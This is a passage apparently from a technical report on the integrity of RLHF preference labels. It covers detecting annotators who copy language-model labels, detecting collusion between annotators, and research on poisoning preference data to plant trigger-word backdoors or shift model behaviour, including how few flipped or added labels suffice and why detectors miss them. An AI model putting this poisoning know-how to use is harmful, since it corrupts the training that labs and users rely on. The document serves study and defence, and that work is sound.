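Software that detects AI writing can't help if the annotator submits only a click. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the lab also have a language model label the comparisons. The lab would then measure how much annotators agree with each other beyond what the model's labels explain.

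The method groups the comparisons by the model's label and calculates correlated agreement within each group. If the model chose A on two comparisons, someone who copied it will probably have chosen A on both. The copier is then no more likely to match a colleague's label for the same comparison than for the other one, so the copier's score drops to about zero. Honest annotators notice some of the same things in a particular pair of answers, so some of their correlated agreement remains.

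1. The lab collects the model's label, *z*, for all or some of the comparisons.
2. For each model label *k* and each pair of annotator labels *h* and *l*, it calculates

$$\Delta_{hlk} = P(h, l \mid z = k) - P(h \mid z = k)\,P(l \mid z = k)$$

and sets *T*(*h*, *l*, *k*) to 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise.

3. For each comparison *q* that annotator *i* labeled, it picks a random colleague *j* who also labeled *q*, and another comparison *q′* that *j* labeled and on which the model gave the same label.
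4. It adds a point if *i* and *j* agree on *q*, and subtracts one if *i*'s label on *q* agrees with *j*'s label on *q′*.
5. It averages the points within each group, then weights each group by its share of the comparisons:

$$S_i = \sum_k P(z = k)\; \underset{q}{\text{average}}\,\big[\,T(x_{iq}, x_{jq}, k) - T(x_{iq}, x_{jq'}, k)\,\big]$$

Here *x*<sub>iq</sub> is the label that annotator *i* gave comparison *q*.

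Suppose the lab's model chooses A on half of the comparisons and B on the rest. Suppose also that honest annotators match its choice 70% of the time and copiers match it 95% of the time. Copiers don't always match because the same model, at random, sometimes gives them a different answer than it gave the lab.

| Pair | Match on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Ordinary score | Match on different comparisons with the same model label | Conditioned score |
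|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 66% | 50% | 0.16 | 58% | 0.08 |
| Honest annotator and copier | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | 68% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 90.5% | 50% | 0.405 | 90.5% | 0 |

Ordinary correlated agreement ranks the copiers above the honest annotators. The conditioned version reverses the order, but it also halves the honest annotators' score because it removes everything they and the model agree on.

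### Which assumptions failed

Zhang and colleagues' strongest guarantee covers every cheating strategy, including one in which a person judges the answers and then blends that judgment with a language model's. It requires that a copied label add almost no information about the right answer once the lab knows its own model's label. It also requires that one copied label add almost no information about another once the lab knows both its own model's label and the right answer.

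A weaker guarantee covers what the paper calls naive strategies, where an annotator judges some comparisons honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. For this, two honest annotators only need to share more information, beyond the lab's model labels, than a copier shares with an honest annotator or with another copier. The paper measures this shared information as

$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = \sum_z P(z) \sum_{x,y} \big|\,P(x, y \mid z) - P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)\,\big|$$

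which is zero if two labels have nothing in common beyond the model's label. (It is twice the average score. The paper treats the two as equal, which doesn't affect who ranks above whom.)

The researchers tested these assumptions by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models each label the data three times. Both conditions for the strong guarantee failed. Two sets of labels from the same model were still related after the researchers controlled for a third set, probably because a model's labels vary on particular comparisons rather than at random.

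The weaker condition mostly held when the lab used the same model as the copiers, but it failed for GPT-4 on preference comparisons. There, two sets of GPT-4 labels shared 0.256 beyond a third set, while two people's labels shared only 0.225. The guarantee therefore failed in the case that matters most for preference labeling, since GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models and this was the only dataset in which people compared chatbot answers.

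The method can still work there if copiers are a minority, because a copier's score then depends mostly on agreement with honest colleagues. If a copier and an honest annotator share 0.10, copiers would score higher than honest annotators only once they made up about 45% of the group. A lab could not rely on this if its annotators used models as often as the people Xu and Malkin surveyed on Mechanical Turk.

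### How well the method found simulated cheaters

The preference dataset contained 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. The dataset's creators had recruited all of them through Prolific. Zhang and colleagues treated these labels as honest and replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters. One kind of cheater always submitted a language model's label, another drew labels at random, and a third gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between zero and 20% of the annotators, and the researchers averaged the AUC over trials with different mixtures.

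| Model that cheaters copied | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Dawid-Skene did at least as well as the new method with every model except GPT-4. The weaker models probably disagreed with people often enough that annotators who copied them stood out as bad. GPT-4's labels were much closer to human ones. Before the researchers accounted for the lab's model labels, GPT-4's label was more informative about an expert's label than another expert's label was. Models in common use in 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, so the first row is the most relevant to labs today.

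The new method was also steadier in that row. In the worst tenth of trials, AUC was at most 0.77 for the new method, 0.43 for correlated agreement and 0.41 for Dawid-Skene, and the last two are worse than guessing.

An AUC of 0.85 isn't high enough to justify dismissing anyone. If the scores of cheaters and honest annotators followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of honest annotators would catch about 43% of the cheaters. With an AUC of 0.70, it would catch about 18%. Some of the original annotators also scored below the average cheater. They may have had harder comparisons or already been cheating, since nobody had verified that the original labels were honest.

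Detection was also easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. The simulated copiers used the model's answer for every comparison, and the lab got labels from the same model, while a real lab would have to guess which one the copiers used. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several candidate models and keeping each annotator's lowest result. This worked best overall in a test where cheaters used two models and the lab had labels from both, but it can't account for a model the lab never tried.

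If every cheater used a different model, their labels would have less in common, and the cheaters would be easier to detect with Dawid-Skene. The lab also doesn't need model labels for every comparison. In most of the tests, labels for half of them were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and sometimes a fifth was enough.

### What happens as models judge more like people

The conditioned score measures what an annotator adds to the model's labels, not whether the annotator copied them. An honest annotator who agrees with the model on everything will also score about zero, and this will happen to more of them as models get closer to human judgment.

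He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one person at a time in a group of annotators with a language model and checked whether the group's overall agreement changed. On film ratings, the model was statistically equivalent to a human annotator (p = 0.004). On fact-checking, the test couldn't establish equivalence (p = 0.155), but this doesn't prove that the model differed from the human annotators.

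Copiers would be much harder to detect if honest annotators' scores fell. For example, with 180 labels per annotator, about the average in the preference dataset, the AUC is about 0.88 when an honest annotator scores 0.08 and a copier scores zero. If better models cut the honest score to 0.04, the AUC falls to about 0.72, and the lab needs four times as many labels from each annotator to restore it to 0.88.

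Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, the agreement left over among people may reflect shared mistakes. For instance, if annotators tend to favor longer answers and the model doesn't, the method will reward annotators for this bias.

Copying still matters when the model is as good as the annotator. If their labels were identical, the main loss would be money, since the lab could have asked the model for much less. But the cases where they would still disagree may be exactly the ones for which the lab hired people. Copied labels also bias tests of whether the model is good enough. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* evaluated models against labels from annotators who had seen model suggestions, and found that the models' measured performance rose significantly. A lab that used copied labels to decide whether AI judges could replace people would overestimate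 the judges.

### Copying between annotators

Annotators can also copy from each other, or one person can use several accounts. One test is to look for pairs of accounts that agree too often, but some honest pairs will match closely by chance, as they do in surveys.

A pool of 500 annotators contains 124,750 pairs. Suppose honest pairs agree 65% of the time and every pair shares 100 comparisons. About 98 honest pairs will then match on 80 or more comparisons. To keep the chance of flagging even one honest pair below 1%, the lab has to set the cutoff at 89 matches.

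This cutoff catches people who copy nearly everything, but not those who copy occasionally. If one annotator copies half of another's answers, the pair will match on 82.5% of comparisons (all of the copied half and 65% of the rest). With 100 shared comparisons, the test would catch such a pair about 5% of the time. Catching 95% of such pairs would require about 310 shared comparisons.

Few pairs of annotators share as many as 310 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' preference dataset had four labels per comparison and about 180 comparisons per annotator, which implies roughly 230 annotators. If the work was assigned at random, any two annotators would have shared only two or three comparisons on average. To test every pair, a lab has to give everyone the same set. With 310 comparisons and 500 annotators, that means paying for 155,000 labels.

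The test can need far fewer shared comparisons if other evidence narrows down the pairs. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants shared the first three of the four numbers in their IP address with another participant, while nobody on Prolific did. Those participants could have been coordinating, or just working in the same building. If such clues left only 20 pairs to test, the cutoff would drop from 89 matches to 81, and the test would catch about 70% of the pairs who copied half their answers, using 100 shared comparisons. The lower cutoff is justified only if the lab chooses these pairs before looking at how often they agree.

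A fixed rate of 65% is also too simple, because two specialists who work on the same clear-cut questions may honestly agree 75% of the time. If a tenth of all pairs were like this, about five of them would reach 89 matches without copying. The lab should therefore compare each pair's agreement rate with the rate at which other people agree on the same comparisons.

Shared unpopular choices are better evidence of copying than shared popular ones. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A on a certain comparison. Two independent annotators would both choose B only 1% of the time, but if one copied the other, both would choose B 10% of the time. Copying therefore makes a shared B ten times as likely, but a shared A only 1.1 times as likely (90% against 81%). However, two annotators who dislike the same style of answer could also share many unpopular choices without copying.

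### When most annotators are dishonest

When most annotators are dishonest, the honest ones can look like the outliers, as can also happen with survey interviewers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a lab can still recover good data if it makes a limited number of trusted judgments itself.

Their setting is a large collection of items that people rate for quality. A fraction α of the raters is reliable. The rest can do anything, including working together with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The lab wants to find the best fraction β of the items, and accepts a set whose average quality is up to ε below that of the true best set, on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many items as raters, the theorem says that the lab can do this with 99% probability if each rater judges about *k* randomly chosen items and the lab judges about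 *k*<sub>0</sub>, where

$$k \sim \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \sim \frac{\log\,(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

Both formulas leave out a constant factor. Neither contains the number of raters, so a project with 10,000 raters and 10,000 items needs no more trusted judgments than one with 1,000 of each.

The proof works because reliable raters roughly agree about which items are better and so form one large cluster. If they make up 30% of the raters, at most three separate clusters of that size can exist. The lab can compare each large cluster's ratings with its own and keep the cluster that matches best.

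Without trusted judgments, a dishonest majority could defeat any method. Suppose 30% of raters are honest and another 30% copy the honest pattern of ratings but attach it to the wrong items. The two groups would be equally large and equally consistent, so nothing in the ratings would show which was honest.

Finding the clusters is the hard part because two raters in a large project will almost never have rated the same item. The algorithm treats the ratings as a large table with most entries missing. It estimates every rater's list of best items at once, while limiting how many distinct patterns the table can contain. Then it scores each estimated list against the lab's own ratings and averages the lists that fit best.

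The theorem shows that recovery is possible, but it requires an impractical amount of work. If 40% of raters are reliable and the lab wants to identify the best half of the items to within 0.1, the formulas give about 780 trusted judgments and 312,500 ratings per person, ignoring the unknown constants. Each person would provide nearly twice as many ratings as there are comparisons in all of HH-RLHF. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of ratings per person is probably higher than necessary, but that the number of trusted judgments is close to the minimum when reliable raters are scarce. If there are more items than raters, the number of ratings per person grows in proportion.

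The theorem also assumes that reliable raters rank items in roughly the same order as the lab, which fits preference labels poorly because honest people can prefer different kinds of answers. They might form several clusters, and a lab that kept only the cluster closest to its own judgments would throw out honest annotators whose tastes differed.

The theorem guarantees good items but doesn't guarantee that the raters are honest. If a group of copiers used a chatbot that matched the lab's judgments well, the algorithm could keep them, and this would count as a success by its standard. A lab that wants human judgments has to make sure its trusted judges don't consult a chatbot either. In Steinhardt and colleagues' procedure, the lab also waits until everyone else has finished before it chooses items at random and rates them, so dishonest raters can't know in advance which items to rate carefully.

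## How few poisoned labels it takes to change a model

The number of labels an attacker must poison depends heavily on how they want to change the trained model's behavior. On one dataset of safety comparisons, researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data and made a model noticeably more harmful, but only when a secret word appeared in the prompt. To make it more harmful on every prompt, they had to poison about 25%.

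### What the attacker can change

An annotator who receives finished comparisons can only flip labels. One who also writes the prompts, as the HH-RLHF annotators did, can add new comparisons that serve the attack. Someone who controls the vendor's files can do both, rewrite the answers, and spread the changes across every annotator's work.

An attacker may try to shift the model's behavior on all prompts, for instance by making its answers longer, or to plant a backdoor, which changes its behavior only when a prompt contains a trigger. A lab can notice a general shift by testing the model on ordinary prompts, provided it measures the quality that changed. These tests will probably miss a backdoor, because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger.

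### Backdoors

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who writes prompts and labels the answers. They added a trigger to some of the prompts in one of HH-RLHF's harmlessness sets, which has roughly 42,500 comparisons, and reversed the labels on those prompts to favor the more harmful answer. Then they trained 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

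The reward model was easy to poison. With the trigger in the prompt, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher in 73.3% of test pairs after clean training, but in only 42.5% after training on data that was 0.5% poisoned. At 10% poison, the figure was 27.2%, close to the 26.7% that would result from reversing all of the clean model's rankings. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% throughout, so an ordinary test would not have detected the poisoning.

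The chatbot was harder to poison than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the reward model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO went through the data twice or if the attack covered a single topic, but the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics. They suggest that RLHF tolerates small amounts of poison for the same reason it tolerates ordinary disagreement among labelers.

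The researchers assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the lab reused the annotators' prompts for PPO. They didn't test a defense, but they note that having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers could make the process more robust.

DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this two-step structure. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the attack on the same data with three models of about 7 billion parameters. They chose which comparisons to poison either at random or with the help of a model already trained on the clean data. The table shows results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5, and a clean reward model measured how much worse the answers became when the trigger was present.

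| Share poisoned | Comparisons | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, chosen | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 40 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | About 210 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | About 430 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | About 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | About 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Poisoning about 210 selected comparisons (0.5% of the data) did as much harm, by GPT-4's ratings, as poisoning 1,700 random ones (4%). The ratings are noisy, though, since random poisoning scored lower at 5% than at 4%. The effect at 0.5% was partial, and it was weaker still on another model, Mistral 7B, where the reward gap was 1.62 at 0.5% and 6.22 at 4%.

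An attacker would also need to know which model the lab was training, because the most effective comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of anomaly detector that had worked on image classifiers. These flagged comparisons with unusual internal representations, unusual gradients or a high loss, and all three mostly failed to find the poison. Removing low-loss comparisons instead caught 60% of the poisoned ones when they had been chosen deliberately, but worked poorly when they had been picked at random. In these tests, 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, so the detectors would presumably do no better at 0.5%.

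None of these detectors searches the prompts, where the same trigger appears repeatedly. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an unusual trigger word could make the poisoned examples easy to find. The detectors' failure is therefore a better reason to check prompts than to give up on detection.

### Results across more models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacker could change prompts and rewrite preferred answers, which would normally require control of the files. The attack poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF and aimed to make the model mention a particular company, politician or political topic when a prompt contained the trigger.

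The effect varied widely by model and target. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. Within one model, Llama 2 7B, the increase was 4 points for Tesla and 96 for Trump. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the largest. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

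Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison, *r*, from 0.01% to 5%, and fitted an equation to the frequency of mentions, *f*. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, it was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

This equation implies that small amounts of poison do little, although the paper concludes that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behavior. Mentions would rise from 0.06% of answers without poison to 0.12% when the poisoned share is 0.5%, and to 4.5% when it is 3%.

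The researchers compared DPO with other ways of learning from preferences, using a backdoor that made answers less helpful or more harmful. A variant designed for noisy labels barely reduced the backdoor's average success score, from 30.0 to 28.6. The most resistant method, IPO, reduced it to 22.7. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense that requires an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, which a lab may not know.

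Poison in two stages of training can also combine. Before preference training, labs usually fine-tune a model to imitate example answers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 0.5% of those examples had almost no effect after clean preference training. When the researchers also poisoned up to 1% of the DPO data, the attack succeeded nearly every time. A lab that tested each stage's data separately could judge both amounts harmless.

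Even much more poisoned data doesn't guarantee a high success rate. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used 10% poisoned pairs in DPO to make models express negative views of AI. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers in training, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. Their scores on the helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark still improved, so a lab wouldn't have noticed the attack from those scores.

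### Flipping labels without changing the text

An attacker who can only flip labels can still change a model's style. To make a model's answers longer, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, using a method they called RankPoison. Longer answers cost more because AI companies often charge by length. The researchers assumed that the attacker can see the whole dataset.

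The poisoned 7-billion-parameter model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73.1% of test prompts. The average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Flipping labels chosen by a cruder method produced longer answers to 57.1% of prompts. In another test, flipping 5% of labels to favor exclamation marks raised their measured frequency from 1.7% to 76.3%.

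Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor without editing any prompts. Its trigger was an ordinary word that many prompts already contained. The model gave longer answers to 70.2% of prompts with the word, but also to 54.4% of prompts without it. Because the effect had spread to prompts without the trigger, a lab that tracked answer length on ordinary prompts might have noticed it.

A defense that removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss reduced the share of longer answers only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. It probably removed some useful safety labels along with the poisoned ones.

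Making a model harmful on all prompts takes many more flipped labels than making it wordy. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels even when they chose the most effective ones, and about 50% when they chose at random. They call flipping even 25% impractical in the real world.

Human labels can also affect a model indirectly. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers used human labels to train a weak model, which then labeled data for a stronger one. As they raised the share of deliberately harmful human labels from 5% to 20%, the stronger model became steadily more harmful. A lab that inspected only the weak model's labels would have no annotator to investigate, because a model produced them.

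In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an existing attack and look for a smaller set of label flips that should produce the same reward model. This is possible when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, because different sets of flips can then have the same combined effect.

One method starts from RankPoison's baseline of flipping 5% of labels and reduces the number of flips by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF and by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF. It achieved no reduction on a dataset with only 3,820 comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the attack still needed about 5,600 to 6,400 flips out of 160,800 labels, and the reduction weakened it. With 30% fewer flips, the increase in answer length for the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 55% to 27%. The method also requires access to the whole labeled dataset,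 which an ordinary annotator wouldn't have.

### A lower limit on the number of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower limit that helps explain why it takes so many more labels to make a model harmful than to make it wordy. They study a simplified form of DPO in which the model represents each prompt and answer by a list of features, ψ, and learns one weight for each feature.

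Training stops when the gradient of the loss is zero, meaning that no small change to the weights would reduce the loss. An attacker who wants training to end at a particular target model must make the gradient zero there. On clean data it usually isn't zero, because training on the honest labels would move the model away from the target. The attacker must therefore flip labels so that the resulting change in the gradient cancels *g*<sup>†</sup>, the gradient of the clean loss at the target.

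Each flip can cancel only so much. In the example of the tenant's deposit, the flip changed the gradient from 0.182 in one direction to 0.818 in the other. That is a change of exactly 1, and it would be the same whatever the scores were. In simplified DPO, flipping a label changes the gradient by

$$\pm\,\beta\,(\psi_A - \psi_B)$$

where β is DPO's temperature, a setting that controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference copy. Each list of features has a length of at most 1, so the difference between two lists has a length of at most 2, and no flip can change the gradient by more than 2β. The number of flips must therefore be at least

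$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where the bars denote the length of the gradient. If the attacker accepts a small leftover gradient ε, the limit falls to (‖*g*<sup>†</sup>‖ − ε)/2β.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 similar comparisons, and honest annotators choose the safe answer in 75% of them. The attacker wants a model that is indifferent between safe and harmful answers. With β = 0.1 and the largest possible feature difference, each comparison contributes an average of (0.75 − 0.5) × 0.2, or 0.05, to the gradient at the target. The total is 5,000, and dividing by 2β gives 25,000 flips. Simple counting gives the same result, since it takes 25,000 flips to turn a 75–25 split into an even one. (The example leaves out a small penalty that also keeps the weights near their starting values.)

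The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset doubles both the gradient and the number of flipped labels needed to change the model. The share needed for a general shift stays at 25%. Making the model wordier takes fewer flipped labels because honest annotators object less strongly to long answers, and some already prefer them.

Yang and colleagues note that a smaller β weakens each flipped label, so an attacker may need more of them to cancel a given gradient. This seems to contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that models were easier to poison when β was smaller. But β also multiplies the gradient of every honest label, so most of its effect cancels out. In the example, a smaller β makes a target that actively prefers harm slightly easier to reach, which fits the experiments.

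The formula gives only a minimum. Some targets cannot be reached by flipping the labels in a given dataset, and finding the smallest set of flips that works is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on real data with only 50 and 401 comparisons, using targets they built to be reachable with 7 and 10 flips.

Their theory also includes conditions under which no set of *K* flips can reach a given target. A lab could use these conditions to rule out some attacks, but it would have to specify the target first, and the guarantee would apply only to the simplified model.

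### Why a backdoor needs so few

The lower limit is compatible with the small numbers of poisoned labels in the backdoor experiments because a backdoor leaves most of the model's behavior unchanged. Suppose a word appears in 400 of the 100,000 prompts, and the attacker wants the model to become indifferent to safety only when the prompt contains that word. The other 99,600 comparisons add nothing to the gradient at this target, because the target agrees with the clean model on them. The limit therefore falls to 100 flips, or 0.1% of the dataset.

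If the trigger doesn't appear in the clean data, no honest label covers it, but the attacker also has no label to flip. The attacker has to add comparisons or edit prompts instead, as in the experiments by Rando and Tramèr and by Pathmanathan and colleagues. The limit on flips doesn't strictly apply to those attacks.

In practice, installing a backdoor took more than a handful of poisoned comparisons. A real language model responds to a prompt with an added trigger word much as it does to the same prompt without it, so honest labels on ordinary safety prompts probably also counteract the backdoor.

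It isn't clear whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. If about 210 comparisons are enough in any dataset, they would make up only 0.02% of a dataset of a million. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, cited in *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning attacks on language models "require a near-constant number of poison samples". The preference experiments don't settle the question, because both backdoor studies of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data used a dataset of one size. A lab would be unwise to assume that a larger dataset makes it proportionally safer.

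### Adding new comparisons

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study attackers who add comparisons to an existing dataset. For DPO, they prove an upper bound on how many comparisons an attacker needs to add to reach a target, assuming the attacker can create any comparison. This bound grows roughly in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

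Yang and colleagues describe this as showing that attackers need to add data in proportion to the dataset. But an upper bound shows only what is sufficient. The lower bound, which shows what is necessary, is

$$n_{\text{added}} \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2 \right\rceil - n_{\text{clean}}$$

Here θ<sup>†</sup> and θ<sub>μ</sub> are the weights of the target and reference models, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, ε′ is the attacker's tolerance, and ξ is a constant of about 0.278. The half-brackets mean rounding up.

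This bound shrinks as the clean dataset grows. If λ is 1 and the expression in parentheses is 30, an attacker must add at least 2,200 comparisons to a clean dataset of 1,000. With 10,000 clean comparisons, the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any attack. The bound must hold for every possible dataset, including one whose honest labels already favor the target. An attacker may therefore still need to add data in proportion to the dataset's size, but nobody has proved that in this setting.

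Nika and colleagues also suggest that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model. In the backdoor experiments, however, backdooring a model took less poison with DPO than with PPO. The theory again relies on the lower bound, so it is not very informative about large datasets, and it covers changes to the whole model rather than to its behavior after a trigger.

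### Three annotators or five hundred

In a dataset of 100,000 labels, 0.5% is 500 labels. If annotators produce 180 labels each, as in Zhang and colleagues' preference dataset, 500 labels is the entire output of about three people. It could also be one label from each of 500 people.

Three people who reverse every choice are easy to find if other annotators label the same comparisons. If honest annotators agree with their colleagues 65% of the time, an honest annotator will match a colleague on about 117 of 180 comparisons, give or take 6, while someone who reverses every choice will match on about 63. If 500 annotators each have one reversed label instead, each annotator's expected number of matches falls by only 0.3, which no test of individual annotators could detect.

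The second pattern is unlikely to come from a conspiracy among annotators. At 180 labels each, the whole dataset needs only about 556 annotators, and 500 of them would have to take part. One person with access to the vendor's files could produce the same pattern. Annotator statistics can therefore help detect a few saboteurs, but not someone who edits the file.

A single prolific annotator is harder to classify. The main HH-RLHF annotators averaged 4% of the data each, so 0.5% of the dataset would be an eighth of one person's work. If that person reversed an eighth of their choices, their agreement with colleagues would fall from 65% to about 61%, and honest annotators could easily differ by that much.

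Grouping labels by the words in the prompt could reveal more about a backdoor than grouping them by annotator. If all 500 poisoned prompts share a trigger, agreement on those prompts would be about 35%, however many annotators the labels were attributed to. The lab would need second opinions on those prompts and a way to search for trigger words it hasn't guessed in advance.

### How realistic the attacks are

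In these experiments, researchers altered public datasets and trained their own models on them. The results show what poisoned labels can do, but they don't document a real attack on a lab's preference data.

The models in the preference experiments described here were also small by 2026 standards. Most had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Size alone probably wouldn't protect a larger model. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between the two sizes they tested, and Fu and colleagues found no consistent trend. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested a different attack, poisoning 1% of the example answers used for fine-tuning instead of preference labels. It found that attack design mattered more than model size. In their most vulnerable configuration, 11 of its 12 models showed the planted behavior more than 70% of the time.

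The attackers in the most efficient experiments knew far more than an annotator normally would. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed the clean dataset and a trained copy of the right model to succeed with only 0.5% of the labels poisoned. Annotators in 2026 often don't know which lab they are working for. Someone inside the lab could have both the dataset and the model, and someone at the vendor would have at least the part of the dataset it delivered.

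If a lab buys equal amounts from 25 vendors, each supplies 4% of the labels. An attacker who controlled one vendor's files could not reach the 5% that the PPO backdoor needed, even by poisoning everything the vendor delivered. To reach 0.5%, the attacker would have to poison one in eight of that vendor's labels.

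## What a trained model reveals about bad labels

Tests of individual annotators can't catch someone who edits a vendor's file and spreads the changes across everybody's work. But the damage might be visible in the model the lab trains on that file. Labs usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Wu, whose participants mostly failed to notice when their own choices were swapped, also tested whether a lab could detect false labels from accuracy.

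### Why accuracy barely moves

Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the results, using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels. The smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of the training labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost 17.4 points and fell to about chance, so its accuracy after training on the original labels must have been about 67%.

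The margin (the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's) fell much faster. Wu estimates that the average margin halves when 16.3% of labels are false for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the margin measures by how much. In the tenant's deposit example, reversing a random 30% of the labels cuts A's share from 82% to 63% and the fitted score difference from 1.5 to 0.52. The margin shrinks by about two-thirds, but A still scores higher, so accuracy stays the same. By this formula, the margin would halve with about 22% of the labels reversed, which is between Wu's two figures.

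False labels do harm when they change the order of answers. A smaller margin alone does not, since the same answers would still win if every score were halved. Accuracy hides many of the changes in order too. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's ranking changed on 11.3% of the test comparisons. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The false labels may not explain all of these changes, because two models trained on clean data with different random seeds would also disagree on some comparisons.

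Accuracy can mislead a lab even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of DPO. The version that represented every comparison equally had the highest test accuracy, about 8 points above the nearest baseline, but a version that learned more from strong preferences wrote better answers.

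Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and a clean reward model scored the pick. Choosing with a clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. All the corrupted models still gave their own picks higher scores when they had more answers to choose from. This would happen even with meaningless scores, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of eight. The test probably overstates the damage somewhat, because the clean reward model used as the judge would give higher scores to picks by models similar to itself.

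The effect also depended on which labels were false. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, both models lost nearly all of their signal, and the smaller one changed 40% of its verdicts, compared with 23% when the 30% with the largest margins were reversed. Wu's explanation is that close comparisons contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

That is hard to reconcile with the loss function, which gives a false label the most influence where the model is most confident. It also conflicts with an experiment in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, where reversing labels on the comparisons whose answers differed most moved the trained model 3.8 times as far from the model trained on clean labels as reversing the same number at random. The conflict may arise because Wu defined a clear comparison by reward scores,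 while the other experiment used features of the text. Until someone resolves it, a lab shouldn't assume that false labels on clear comparisons are harmless.

### Comparing training runs

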